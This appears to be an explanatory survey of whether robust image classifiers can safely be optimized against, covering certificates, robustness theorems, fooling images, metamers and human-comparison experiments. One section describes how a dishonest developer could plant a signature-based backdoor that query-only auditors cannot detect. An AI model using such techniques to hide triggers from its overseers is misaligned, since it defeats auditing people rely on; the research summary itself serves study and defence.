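A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same within some radius of an input, but not that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. For example, if a network classifies a patch of static as "dog", the static can have a valid certificate for "dog". A classifier that answers "dog" to every input has an unlimited certified radius around each one.

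An optimizer can even find nonsense images with larger certified radii than real photographs have. For the linear scorer with 3,072 weights of 0.02 or −0.02, an image's radius is its exact distance from the threshold, which equals its score divided by the length of the weight vector, about 1.11. A photograph that scores 3, or 95% "dog", has a radius of 2.7. The highest-scoring image is a map of the signs of the weights. If plain grey scores 0, this image scores about 31 and has a radius of nearly 28, the largest of any image that the scorer calls "dog". Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves all its answers unchanged, so smoothing would not help.

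In a network with a known Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is likewise proportional to the top class's lead over the runner-up, so maximizing the lead also maximizes the radius. Accepting only results with large certified radii would not filter out false positives found by maximizing the lead, and might select for them.

Certificates are more useful around inputs that people have checked. Suppose a person confirms that a photograph shows a dog, and every image within the certified radius also shows a dog. The certificate then proves the classifier right about all of those images. But the certificate doesn't prove that the nearby images show dogs, so that has to be assumed. The equivalent assumption failed for a certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested, which kept its answers on edited digits that people read differently. It could also fail for text, because the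 certificates that Brau and colleagues describe cover a number of edits, and a single edit can reverse a text's meaning.

### The missing specification

A proof of target safety would have to show that every high-scoring input within the optimizer's reach is an instance of the concept. The score is a program, so it can be used in a mathematical proof, but the proof also requires an exact definition of the concept, and nobody has one for "dog" or "good answer". Engineers train classifiers on labelled examples because they cannot write such a definition. If they had one that a computer could evaluate quickly, the optimizer could maximize it directly, without a classifier.

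Proofs can still cover conditions that people know how to state. For example, an engineer might prove that a model for scoring building designs never gives a high score to a design with an overloaded beam. This would rule out one kind of false positive, but not the kinds that nobody had thought to specify.

Developers could also define the concept using a slow model trained to predict what a panel of experts would conclude after a week of study, then prove that a fast classifier accepts nothing the slow model would reject. This proof would be useful if the slow model were reliable on unusual inputs, but the slow model is also learned, and the fast classifier could still accept anything the slow model wrongly accepts. The proof would also have to cover the slow model's behaviour on every reachable input, which is much harder than running the model on a few inputs.

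### Theorems about every classifier

A certificate applies to one trained network. Other results show limits on how robust any classifier can be on a given kind of data, or how much must be sacrificed to make one robust. These results concern small changes to ordinary inputs, so they are only partly relevant to target safety. For example, an attacker's ability to disguise a dog as something else does not hurt someone who maximizes the "dog" score.

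#### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a concept that has an exact definition. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on, and measuring the point's distance from the centre would give the right answer every time.

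An ordinary network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search confined to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The inner sphere is a simple concept, "one unit from the centre", but the network also confidently assigned it some points more than 2 units from the centre. These false positives were far outside the data.

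Gilmer and colleagues then proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 500, this gives 0.10 with 1% errors and 0.21 with one error in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors cluster around one pole, a cluster that covers 1% of the surface stretches nearly to the equator, where most points are.

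The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere and that some errors remain, but it assumes nothing about the classifier. It shows that robustness in this setting requires an extremely low error rate, not that robustness is impossible. A network whose units square their inputs learned a boundary with no errors from 50 million points. When trained on only a million, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. When training started from a perfect boundary, 1,000 ordinary steps brought adversarial examples back, because training lowered the average loss but made the worst case worse. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

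The spheres also show how a classifier can be too stable. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still make only one error in 10^14. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attacks such a classifier by changing only the coordinates it ignores, which can move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the classifier's output.

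The distance bound does not apply directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images but is, on average, a distance of 6.59 from an image. For a real network that misclassified 0.7% of images, the nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. A digit classifier could therefore become far more robust without making fewer errors on ordinary images.

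#### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves the stronger result that if a class takes up enough of the input space, nearly every member lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. A review in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes the version for images. If the data spread across the whole space of possible pixel values and no class is too concentrated, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples, so robustness is infeasible.

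Photographs probably do not satisfy the assumptions, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The same review cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class is concentrated enough. No theorem establishes whether real concepts meet that condition.

#### More data and larger networks

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many examples robust learning needs. In one simple model, the data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), resisting L∞ attacks in this model multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of values in each input. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 photograph, though the theorem leaves out constant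 factors. The team saw a similar gap in experiments on real image datasets, so the need for more data seems to carry over, even if the exact factor does not.

Learning a robust classifier does not always require more examples. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018), proved that for linear classifiers an attacker does not raise the standard worst-case bound on the number of examples. For other families of classifier, an attacker can raise or lower the quantity that controls the bound. The linear result is compatible with the result for the two clouds, which are unusually easy to learn without an attacker, because its bound covers all data, including data that are hard to learn anyway. The linear result also guarantees only performance close to that of the best robust linear classifier, which may not be very good.

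Robustness also seems to require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, which happens when a network memorizes its training data. If a network with p parameters does this for n examples with d values each, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

ε · √(nd/p),

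where ε measures how far the network's error on the training data falls below the noise level. Memorizing n labels takes about n parameters, but memorizing them with a smooth function takes about n × d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks up to twice that size without making them fully robust. Size on its own is therefore not enough, and the theorem does not imply that it would be.

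The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that any smooth function of the inputs rarely strays far from its average, as is true for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* extends it to data without the second property. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants. For 50,000 examples in two classes and 95% confidence, it applies only if more than a fifth of the labels are wrong, so it gives no bound for a carefully labelled collection. The theorem is better evidence about how the necessary size of a classifier grows with the data than about the size any particular classifier needs.

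#### Flaws that nobody can find

Even when a robust classifier exists, verifying its robustness can take too much computation. Complete verification is NP-complete, and Khan and colleagues note that computing an exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. These are worst-case results, and engineers avoid the hard cases by designing networks that are easy to verify, such as LipNeXt, and accepting lower accuracy.

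Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe how a dishonest developer could add a check to a finished classifier based on digital signatures, which software makers use to prove that an update is genuine. The altered classifier could, for example, read the faintest part of each pixel value as a message and a signature. The classifier changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Anyone with the secret key can trigger this change by altering an image almost invisibly. Without the key, someone who can only query the classifier cannot find an input on which it differs from the original, unless they can forge signatures.

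"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, for learning methods built on random features, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor even from people who have the model's weights and training data. The developer only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. This result rests on standard cryptographic assumptions.

If the original classifier was robust, the altered one passes the same tests even though every image now has an adversarial example. An auditor therefore cannot feasibly prove robustness by queries alone when the developer may be dishonest. The signature method requires no assumptions about the data, so this limit applies to real concepts as well as to spheres. Certificates are still possible, because if an auditor can confirm from the weights that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no hidden trigger can work within the certified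 radius.

Like the auditor, an optimizer that can only query the score could not find the trigger without forging a signature, so such a flaw endangers someone who maximizes the score mainly if the optimizer or its maker has the key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser and other co-authors on removing backdoors without detecting them. Flaws that arise in ordinary training have no cryptographic protection. An optimizer can find them by following gradients, but developers can use the same method to find them first.

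## What maximizing a robust classifier's score produces

The most direct way to find out where a classifier's score peaks is to have a program change an image's pixels to raise the score for one class, then look at the result. The result is usually static or an abstract pattern for an ordinary network, but often a recognisable picture for an adversarially trained one. The picture's quality depends heavily on the search method.

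### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that ordinary networks would classify with high confidence. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the highest-scoring image for each class. One version changed individual pixels, and another changed small programs that draw regular patterns. People had already used such programs to breed pictures of recognisable objects, so this version could have produced such pictures too.

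Maximizing the network's score mostly produced unrecognisable images. On handwritten digits, evolving the pixels for fewer than 50 generations produced static that the network classified as a particular digit with 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, where the median across the thousand classes was 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. Evolving programs that draw images, instead of evolving the pixels directly, raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations, which is similar to the network's confidence on real photographs. Following the gradient of the network's score also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

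Many of the patterns contained some features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Patterns often repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn parts and textures instead of an object's overall structure. A classifier only has to tell the classes in its training data apart, so an image can score highly with just the features that distinguish one class from the others.

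"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also tested a simple form of adversarial training, in which a new network was trained with the fooling images added as a separate class. On digits, new searches fooled the new network just as thoroughly, even after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88% to 12%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of drawing program, in the fooling-image class. It had learned to detect the style of the drawing programs, which would not help against a search that made images in some other way.

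### Pictures from one robust classifier

Five years later, in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) optimized images to raise the scores of an adversarially trained network. The network had been trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3, enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The optimization ran for 60 steps with an L2 budget of 40, enough to change every value by about 26 levels.

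The team started each optimization from a random seed image, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the photographs in its class. This distribution captures the average picture and how the pixel values vary together, so a seed already has the colours and rough layout typical of its class. The budget also keeps the result fairly close to the seed, because it is small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet pictures, which is about 130.

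Maximizing the robust classifier's score produced varied and often realistic pictures of the chosen classes, although the classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Santurkar and colleagues measured the pictures' quality automatically in two ways. The Inception Score is high when a separate network confidently recognises a class in each picture and the pictures cover many classes. Real ImageNet photographs scored 332, the robust classifier's pictures 259, and those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, 233. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The robust classifier's pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

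Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks. Raising one network's score probably inflated the other network's confidence too. Anyone who checks an optimizer's output with a second classifier faces the same problem.

The team did not measure how much the seeds contributed, but other experiments suggest that maximizing a score can produce recognisable features without them. Using a network trained on nine broad classes, the team started from photographs of other classes and allowed changes of up to a distance of 300, out of a possible 388. The results still resembled the target class. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximized individual internal features of robust networks instead of class scores. Maximizing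 a given feature produced the same recognisable concept whether they started from a photograph or from random noise.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried to change one image until a network's internal features matched those of an unrelated image. With an ordinary network, the altured image could match the second while still looking like the first. With a robust network, a close match required changes far larger than those allowed in training, and the result resembled the second image. Training against tiny changes had evidently affected the network's behaviour far from the training photographs, which is some of the best evidence that local robustness might spread.

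#### What the pictures get wrong

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the experiment with a classifier that used randomized smoothing. The images again looked like the target class but often lacked overall coherence. The one for "solar dish", for example, showed several overlapping dishes. With little noise in the smoothing, maximizing the score scattered features of the class around the image. Adding more noise, which makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, tended to produce a single object.

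The overlapping dishes resemble the repeated patterns in the 2014 fooling images. Maximizing a robust classifier's score produces recognisable parts instead of meaningless texture, but the score can still rise when those parts are arranged in a way that no photograph would show.

A robust classifier can also learn the wrong cue. Santurkar and colleagues trained one network to tell horses from zebras under L∞ attacks, and it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. Maximizing its "horse" score on a photograph of a zebra did not produce a plausible horse. A small attack cannot remove a blue sky, so adversarial training does not penalize relying on it. A network trained with L2 attacks on the same photographs gave better results.

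#### Why the gradients look like the class

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than pixels can, so most changes to the pixels lead away from anything that looks like a photograph. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in any direction, but the network must still respond to the differences between real classes, or it would misclassify the training photographs. It therefore stays sensitive mostly to changes that could occur between real photographs, and its gradient points in those directions.

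Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, a network is insensitive to changes that lead away from real images exactly when its gradients point along directions in which real images vary. They also found that networks with more of this insensitivity had more natural-looking gradients. The theorem applies only to gradients at real images, so it guarantees nothing about optimization that starts from random noise or has moved far from any real image.

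### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues started their climbs from static. For each class c, they studied the set of all images x to which a network gives more than 90% confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they set every value at random, repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of log p(c | x), and clipped any value that left the permitted range. They stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%. A million samples for each class gave a picture of how widely the accepted images spread.

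Their main measure of spread is the participation ratio. A cloud of points has a set of perpendicular axes, and the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along those axes are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. The ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer" version of the usual count of dimensions. The ratio can never exceed that count.

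For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios, but even the most robust averaged about 250. The table shows the range of results with four of the networks whose samples the team displayed.

| Images (Salvatore and colleagues) | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
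|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| Robust network, 2020 | 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| Robust network, 2020, extra data | 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | horse, dog |
| Robust network, 2023 | 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | deer, dog, horse |
| Real photographs of one class | – | about 10 | all |

For the last two networks, the table gives ratios only for the classes with recognisable samples. Samples from most other classes looked like noise. A network can therefore resist small attacks on 71% of test photographs and still confidently classify noise as examples of most of its classes.

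The same gap appears in larger images. At a threshold of 80% confidence, an ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Samples from the most robust ImageNet networks began to show recognisable textures and parts of objects.

#### What the ratio measures

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The samples support the broad claim that networks accept vast numbers of images people would reject, but the participation ratio is weaker evidence for the size of the excess.

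Strictly speaking, the accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions for any of these networks, because confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image at 91% is surrounded by other images above 90%. The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and much of that spread comes from the static at the start. A million images of pure static would have a ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's 3,060 mainly reflects how little the climb had to change the static. This is still a problem for anyone maximizing the score, because almost any patch of static lies close to an image that the network confidently calls a cat.

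The ratio can also be low when the images vary in many independent ways. If one direction has a variance of 3,000 and 3,000 other directions have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 6,000² / (3,000² + 3,000), or about 4, even though the images vary in 3,001 independent directions. The ratio of 80 for deer therefore does not mean that the network has nearly learned the human concept.

A second measure avoids some of these problems. It compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. These distances tend to be almost equal when the samples can vary in many ways. By this measure, the samples for the most robust networks had about 150 dimensions, those for ordinary networks at least 500, and real photographs about 20. The figures for networks are underestimates, because a million samples are too few to fill such large sets. Salvatore and colleagues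 also compared the main directions in which the samples and real photographs vary. Even for the most robust networks, these directions matched only slightly better than chance.

### Start, threshold and search method

Santurkar and colleagues maximized a robust classifier's score and got recognizable images, but when Salvatore and colleagues did the same with robust classifiers, they mostly got noise. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this apparent conflict.

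The most obvious difference is the starting image. A seed fitted to a class already has roughly the right colours in roughly the right places, and uniform static does not. But Engstrom and colleagues also started from noise and got recognisable features, so the starting image is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training also differed, because the networks used to make pictures were trained against L2 changes to large photographs and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained against L∞ changes to thumbnails.

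The stopping rule may matter as much. Santurkar and colleagues ran a fixed number of steps. Salvatore and colleagues stopped at the first image above 90%, so their samples score close to that threshold and may retain static that more steps would remove. These samples show that high-confidence false positives exist, which is enough to violate target safety at that threshold, but they don't show what the highest-scoring image looks like.

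The noisy samples scored above the 90% threshold, whereas robust CIFAR-10 networks usually give real examples of a class only 60% to 70%. This makes the finding more worrying, because an optimizer choosing between one of these samples and a typical photograph would pick the noisy sample.

For two pairs of network and class, the search never reached 90%. One was "horse" in the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the most robust of the 18. Very robust networks may have fewer false positives to find, but a better search might also have succeeded, since Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to make the search work on robust networks.

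#### The same target, two searches

CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, shows how much the search method matters. Real images usually score about 0.3 for a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from static and raised the score to 0.6, twice that of a real image, but every sample still looked like noise. The samples for a meaningless string of letters had about the same participation ratio as those for "a photo of a bedroom".

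*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) generated recognisable images of volcanoes and winter streets from the same type of CLIP model, without adversarial training. Fort and Whitaker built each image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. A change to a coarse layer affects a large area, so the search favours broad shapes over fine static. They also averaged the gradient over randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got the familiar meaningless patterns.

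Fort and Whitaker's search still found one kind of false positive. CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the words of the description, so the search tended to produce images with those words in them. They discouraged this by lowering the score of images that matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". This worked because people had noticed the problem in the output and thought of a correction.

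Recognisable pictures are therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe to maximize, as the CrossMax defense also showed. A search that favours natural-looking images can produce good pictures from a fragile classifier. The score itself doesn't prevent a different or stronger search from finding noise, which CLIP can score far above real photographs.

Adversarial training changes the function being optimized. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels often produces recognisable features with a robust network, but rarely with an ordinary one. Robustness moves the high-scoring images closer to the human concept, but on present evidence they do not fully match it. The remaining errors include duplicated objects, misleading backgrounds and, for most CIFAR-10 classes, noise.

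### Whether dimension explains fragility

Salvatore and colleagues go further and propose that the size of the accepted sets causes adversarial examples. If the set for "cat" reaches into nearly every part of the space of images, then any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as "cat". They conclude that a network cannot become robust until its accepted sets have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

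They illustrate the idea with a simple model, in which the accepted set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a randomly placed centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so two random images are D/6 = 512 apart in squared distance. An ellipsoid that is long enough in d directions removes the difference in those directions and leaves (D − d)/6. The second term adds back some distance if the ellipsoid is too short.

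With the axis lengths that Salvatore and colleagues chose, R is about 19. The formula gives a squared distance of about 510 for a 10-dimensional set, 470 for 250 dimensions and 13 for 3,060. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, they quote about 50, but the formula gives 11. Either way, the distance falls sharply as the set's dimension approaches that of the whole space.

Real networks followed the same trend. The squared distance from static to the first accepted image was near zero for the networks with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. When the team started from photographs of other classes, they found slightly shorter distances but a similar ranking of networks, at least for the "truck" class they tested.

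However, the model does not explain the size of the effect. An attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of at most 3, which is too small to cross even the shortest distances in the model. A set with 250 dimensions is also about 96% as far from a random image as a set with 10. The most robust networks still fail on more than a quarter of test images, though they should have little left to gain if dimension were the main cause of fragility.

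The choice of a 90% threshold also weakens the causal claim. If all the scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities are halved, the highest-scoring class stays the same for every image, so the network's true robust accuracy does not change. But the accepted sets shrink. When the other nine classes are tied, for example, the winning class needs a lead of 8.8 in the original scores to reach 90%, up from 4.4. Robust networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, so part of the correlation across the 18 networks may simply reflect confidence.

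Multiplying the scores by a large number has the opposite effect. Nearly every image then gets more than 90% confidence for some class, so at least one of the ten classes accepts roughly a tenth or more of all possible images. A network that was perfectly robust around every photograph would remain so. A classifier can therefore be locally robust and still accept a large set of images, but it would not be target-safe, because most of those images would be static. A classifier that is safe to maximize must give static a low score for every class.

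Earlier measurements found the opposite correlation. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random slices of image space and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed before it contained an image that the network assigned to a class with 50% confidence. If slices with few dimensions are enough, the set of accepted images must be large. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, these sets had more than 3,000 dimensions. The sets were larger for networks that were more robust to random noise and other common image corruptions, for wider networks, and for networks trained on more data.

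These results show that improving a network can enlarge its accepted sets. They do not contradict the later results outright, because resistance to random damage is different from resistance to attack, and the two methods measure size differently. Fort and colleagues also found that averaging the predictions of several networks shrinks the sets, but such ensembles have a poor record against adaptive attacks, so a smaller accepted set is evidently not enough for robustness.

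Changing the accepted sets directly would give better evidence than comparing finished networks. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its accepted sets, so adversarial training could have lowered the dimension and raised the robustness separately. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran the corresponding test for gradients by training classifiers to have gradients that look meaningful to people. The classifiers became significantly more robust to attack. A similar experiment on accepted sets would involve training networks to give low confidence to the noise that a search finds, then measuring whether ordinary photographs become harder to attack and whether a new search still finds noise.

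## Whether robust classifiers and people agree on category boundaries

So far, the researchers who maximized a classifier's score have mostly judged the resulting images themselves. Psychologists and neuroscientists have also shown such images to people in controlled experiments. They want to know where a classifier's category boundaries lie in the space of images, which is where its answer changes, and whether people's answers change in the same places. If the boundaries matched everywhere, including between "dog" and "nothing in particular", a search for a high "dog" score would find only images that people call dogs.

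### Attacks that also work on people

The experiment that made Davis hopeful is the best evidence of agreement. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of nine kinds of animal until a network changed its answer, then asked people what they saw. They used one ordinary network and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The alterations had L2 budgets of up to 30, enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 image by about 20 of its 255 levels. The 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine labels.

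Alterations designed with the ordinary network hardly affected people at any budget up to 30. Alterations designed with the network trained at a budget of 3 stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When these alterations targeted a particular other animal, people named it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect. Random changes of size 30 also had almost no effect. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the same work, reports that people made errors on 13.4% of randomly altered images and 11.6% of unaltered ones.

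For changes of size 20, the error rate was about the same whether people saw the image for a tenth of a second or eight tenths. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, later used a similar method to shift the activity of chosen sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*).

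Attacks on robust networks exploit what people see, which is striking because attacks on ordinary networks exploit patterns that people ignore. The robust networks were not trained on human responses to altered images, and the alterations were up to ten times larger than those in training.

The match was still incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers shifted by the same amount. The task also didn't let people answer "none of these". People chose the target label 70% of the time for images that started as random static, more often than for altered photographs, even though the images made from static were often unconvincing for some animals. Choosing "crab" from nine labels may therefore mean only that the other eight fit worse.

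### Images that a network treats as the same

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether image changes that affect a network also affect people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the reverse: whether images that are the same to a network are also the same to people. They borrowed the idea of metamers from colour vision, where the word refers to physically different lights that look identical. To make a model metamer of a photograph, they ran the photograph through a network, recorded the activity at one stage, and then adjusted random static until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage.

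Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it. If an image matches a photograph of a dog at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, and the network calls it a dog with about the same score. A metamer that people cannot recognise is therefore a false positive that scores about as high as a real photograph.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten ordinary networks, they recognised most metamers from early stages but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Networks that recognise speech showed a similar pattern. But no training method made late-stage metamers as recognisable as natural images. Offering only 16 categories also makes the results look better than they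 are, because people can often guess the right category from a badly distorted image.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could be due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks whose designs made them about equally resistant to attacks. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking the image, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The first network's metamers were substantially more recognisable.

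A network can be locally robust and still disagree with people about category boundaries. It can give the same answer to images that look alike to people and also give that answer to images in which people recognize nothing.

Much of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network. When other networks failed to recognise a network's metamers, people usually failed too. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, which suggests that it removes some of what is specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes adjusting static so that several networks respond to it as they do to a photograph, switching between networks every few steps. With a suitable search method, this produced recognisable images even when matching the networks' late stages. This is encouraging for ensembles,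 but CrossMax shows that recognisable images do not prove robustness.

### Making classifiers disagree

Most tests of agreement have a weakness, which is that two good classifiers give the same answers to nearly all ordinary images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. In its simplest form, their score for an image x is

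min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) },

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that classifier A gives to class a, and p_B(b | x) the probability that classifier B gives to a different class b. If A is 90% sure of a 7 and B is 80% sure of a 3, the score is 0.8. Whatever a person then says, at least one of the two classifiers is wrong by that person's standard. The search needs no perturbation budget and no assumption about the correct label, because people supply the label at the end.

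Golan and colleagues started from static and optimised images so that two networks would classify them differently, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When both networks were ordinary, the images usually meant nothing to people. When one had adversarial training, people's judgments tended to match that network's. But when both were robust, the images were often unrecognisable, like many of the samples that Salvatore and colleagues optimised from noise. Such images are false positives, but they do not show where a network's boundary between lions and race cars lies.

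Reznik and colleagues examined category boundaries in November 2026, using the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks whose accuracies appear in the earlier benchmark table. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs, rather than adjusting pixels, so that every candidate would contain something like an object. They specified each candidate with 130 numbers, of which 128 vary the picture and two control the mix of two classes.

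For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, the search tried to minimize

−log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x),

which is small only when both networks are confident in their different answers. The search method, called CMA-ES, draws 22 candidates at random around a current best guess, scores them, and moves the guess and the spread of future candidates towards the better ones. It repeats this up to 500 times. Because it uses no gradients, gradient masking cannot mislead it. There were six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, drawn from eight classes such as lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in all.

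Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so every image had ten judgments. They chose between the two classes the networks had picked, with no time limit, and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or a guess.

| Who predicts a participant's choice (Reznik and colleagues) | Images | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | made with that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
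| 17 further robust networks, average | all | 67.3% |
| One other participant, average | all | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other participants | made with a given network | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Unclear images do not explain the result in the first row. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched about 93% of the time. On a measure that also included the confidence of the networks and people, the two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people, and the two transformers showed no clear correspondence.

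#### Why the networks averaged 50%

Each image in the first row was made using two networks that give opposite answers about it, and the participant has to choose one of those answers. Exactly one network matches each choice, so the pair must average 50% however good or bad both networks are. The four results in the experiment do average 50.0%. The first row is therefore not evidence that robust networks recognize lions no better than chance.

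The design fixed the networks' average score at 50%, but individual networks could score higher or lower. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's preferences, with as much random variation as real people show. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of choices on its own images, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. In the real experiment, no network did significantly better than any other, and no pair split more unevenly than 58 to 42.

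So no single network is much closer to the human boundaries than the other three. The 50% score doesn't measure how far they all are from those boundaries, because four excellent networks with rare mistakes would also score about 50% if the search found each one's mistakes equally easily.

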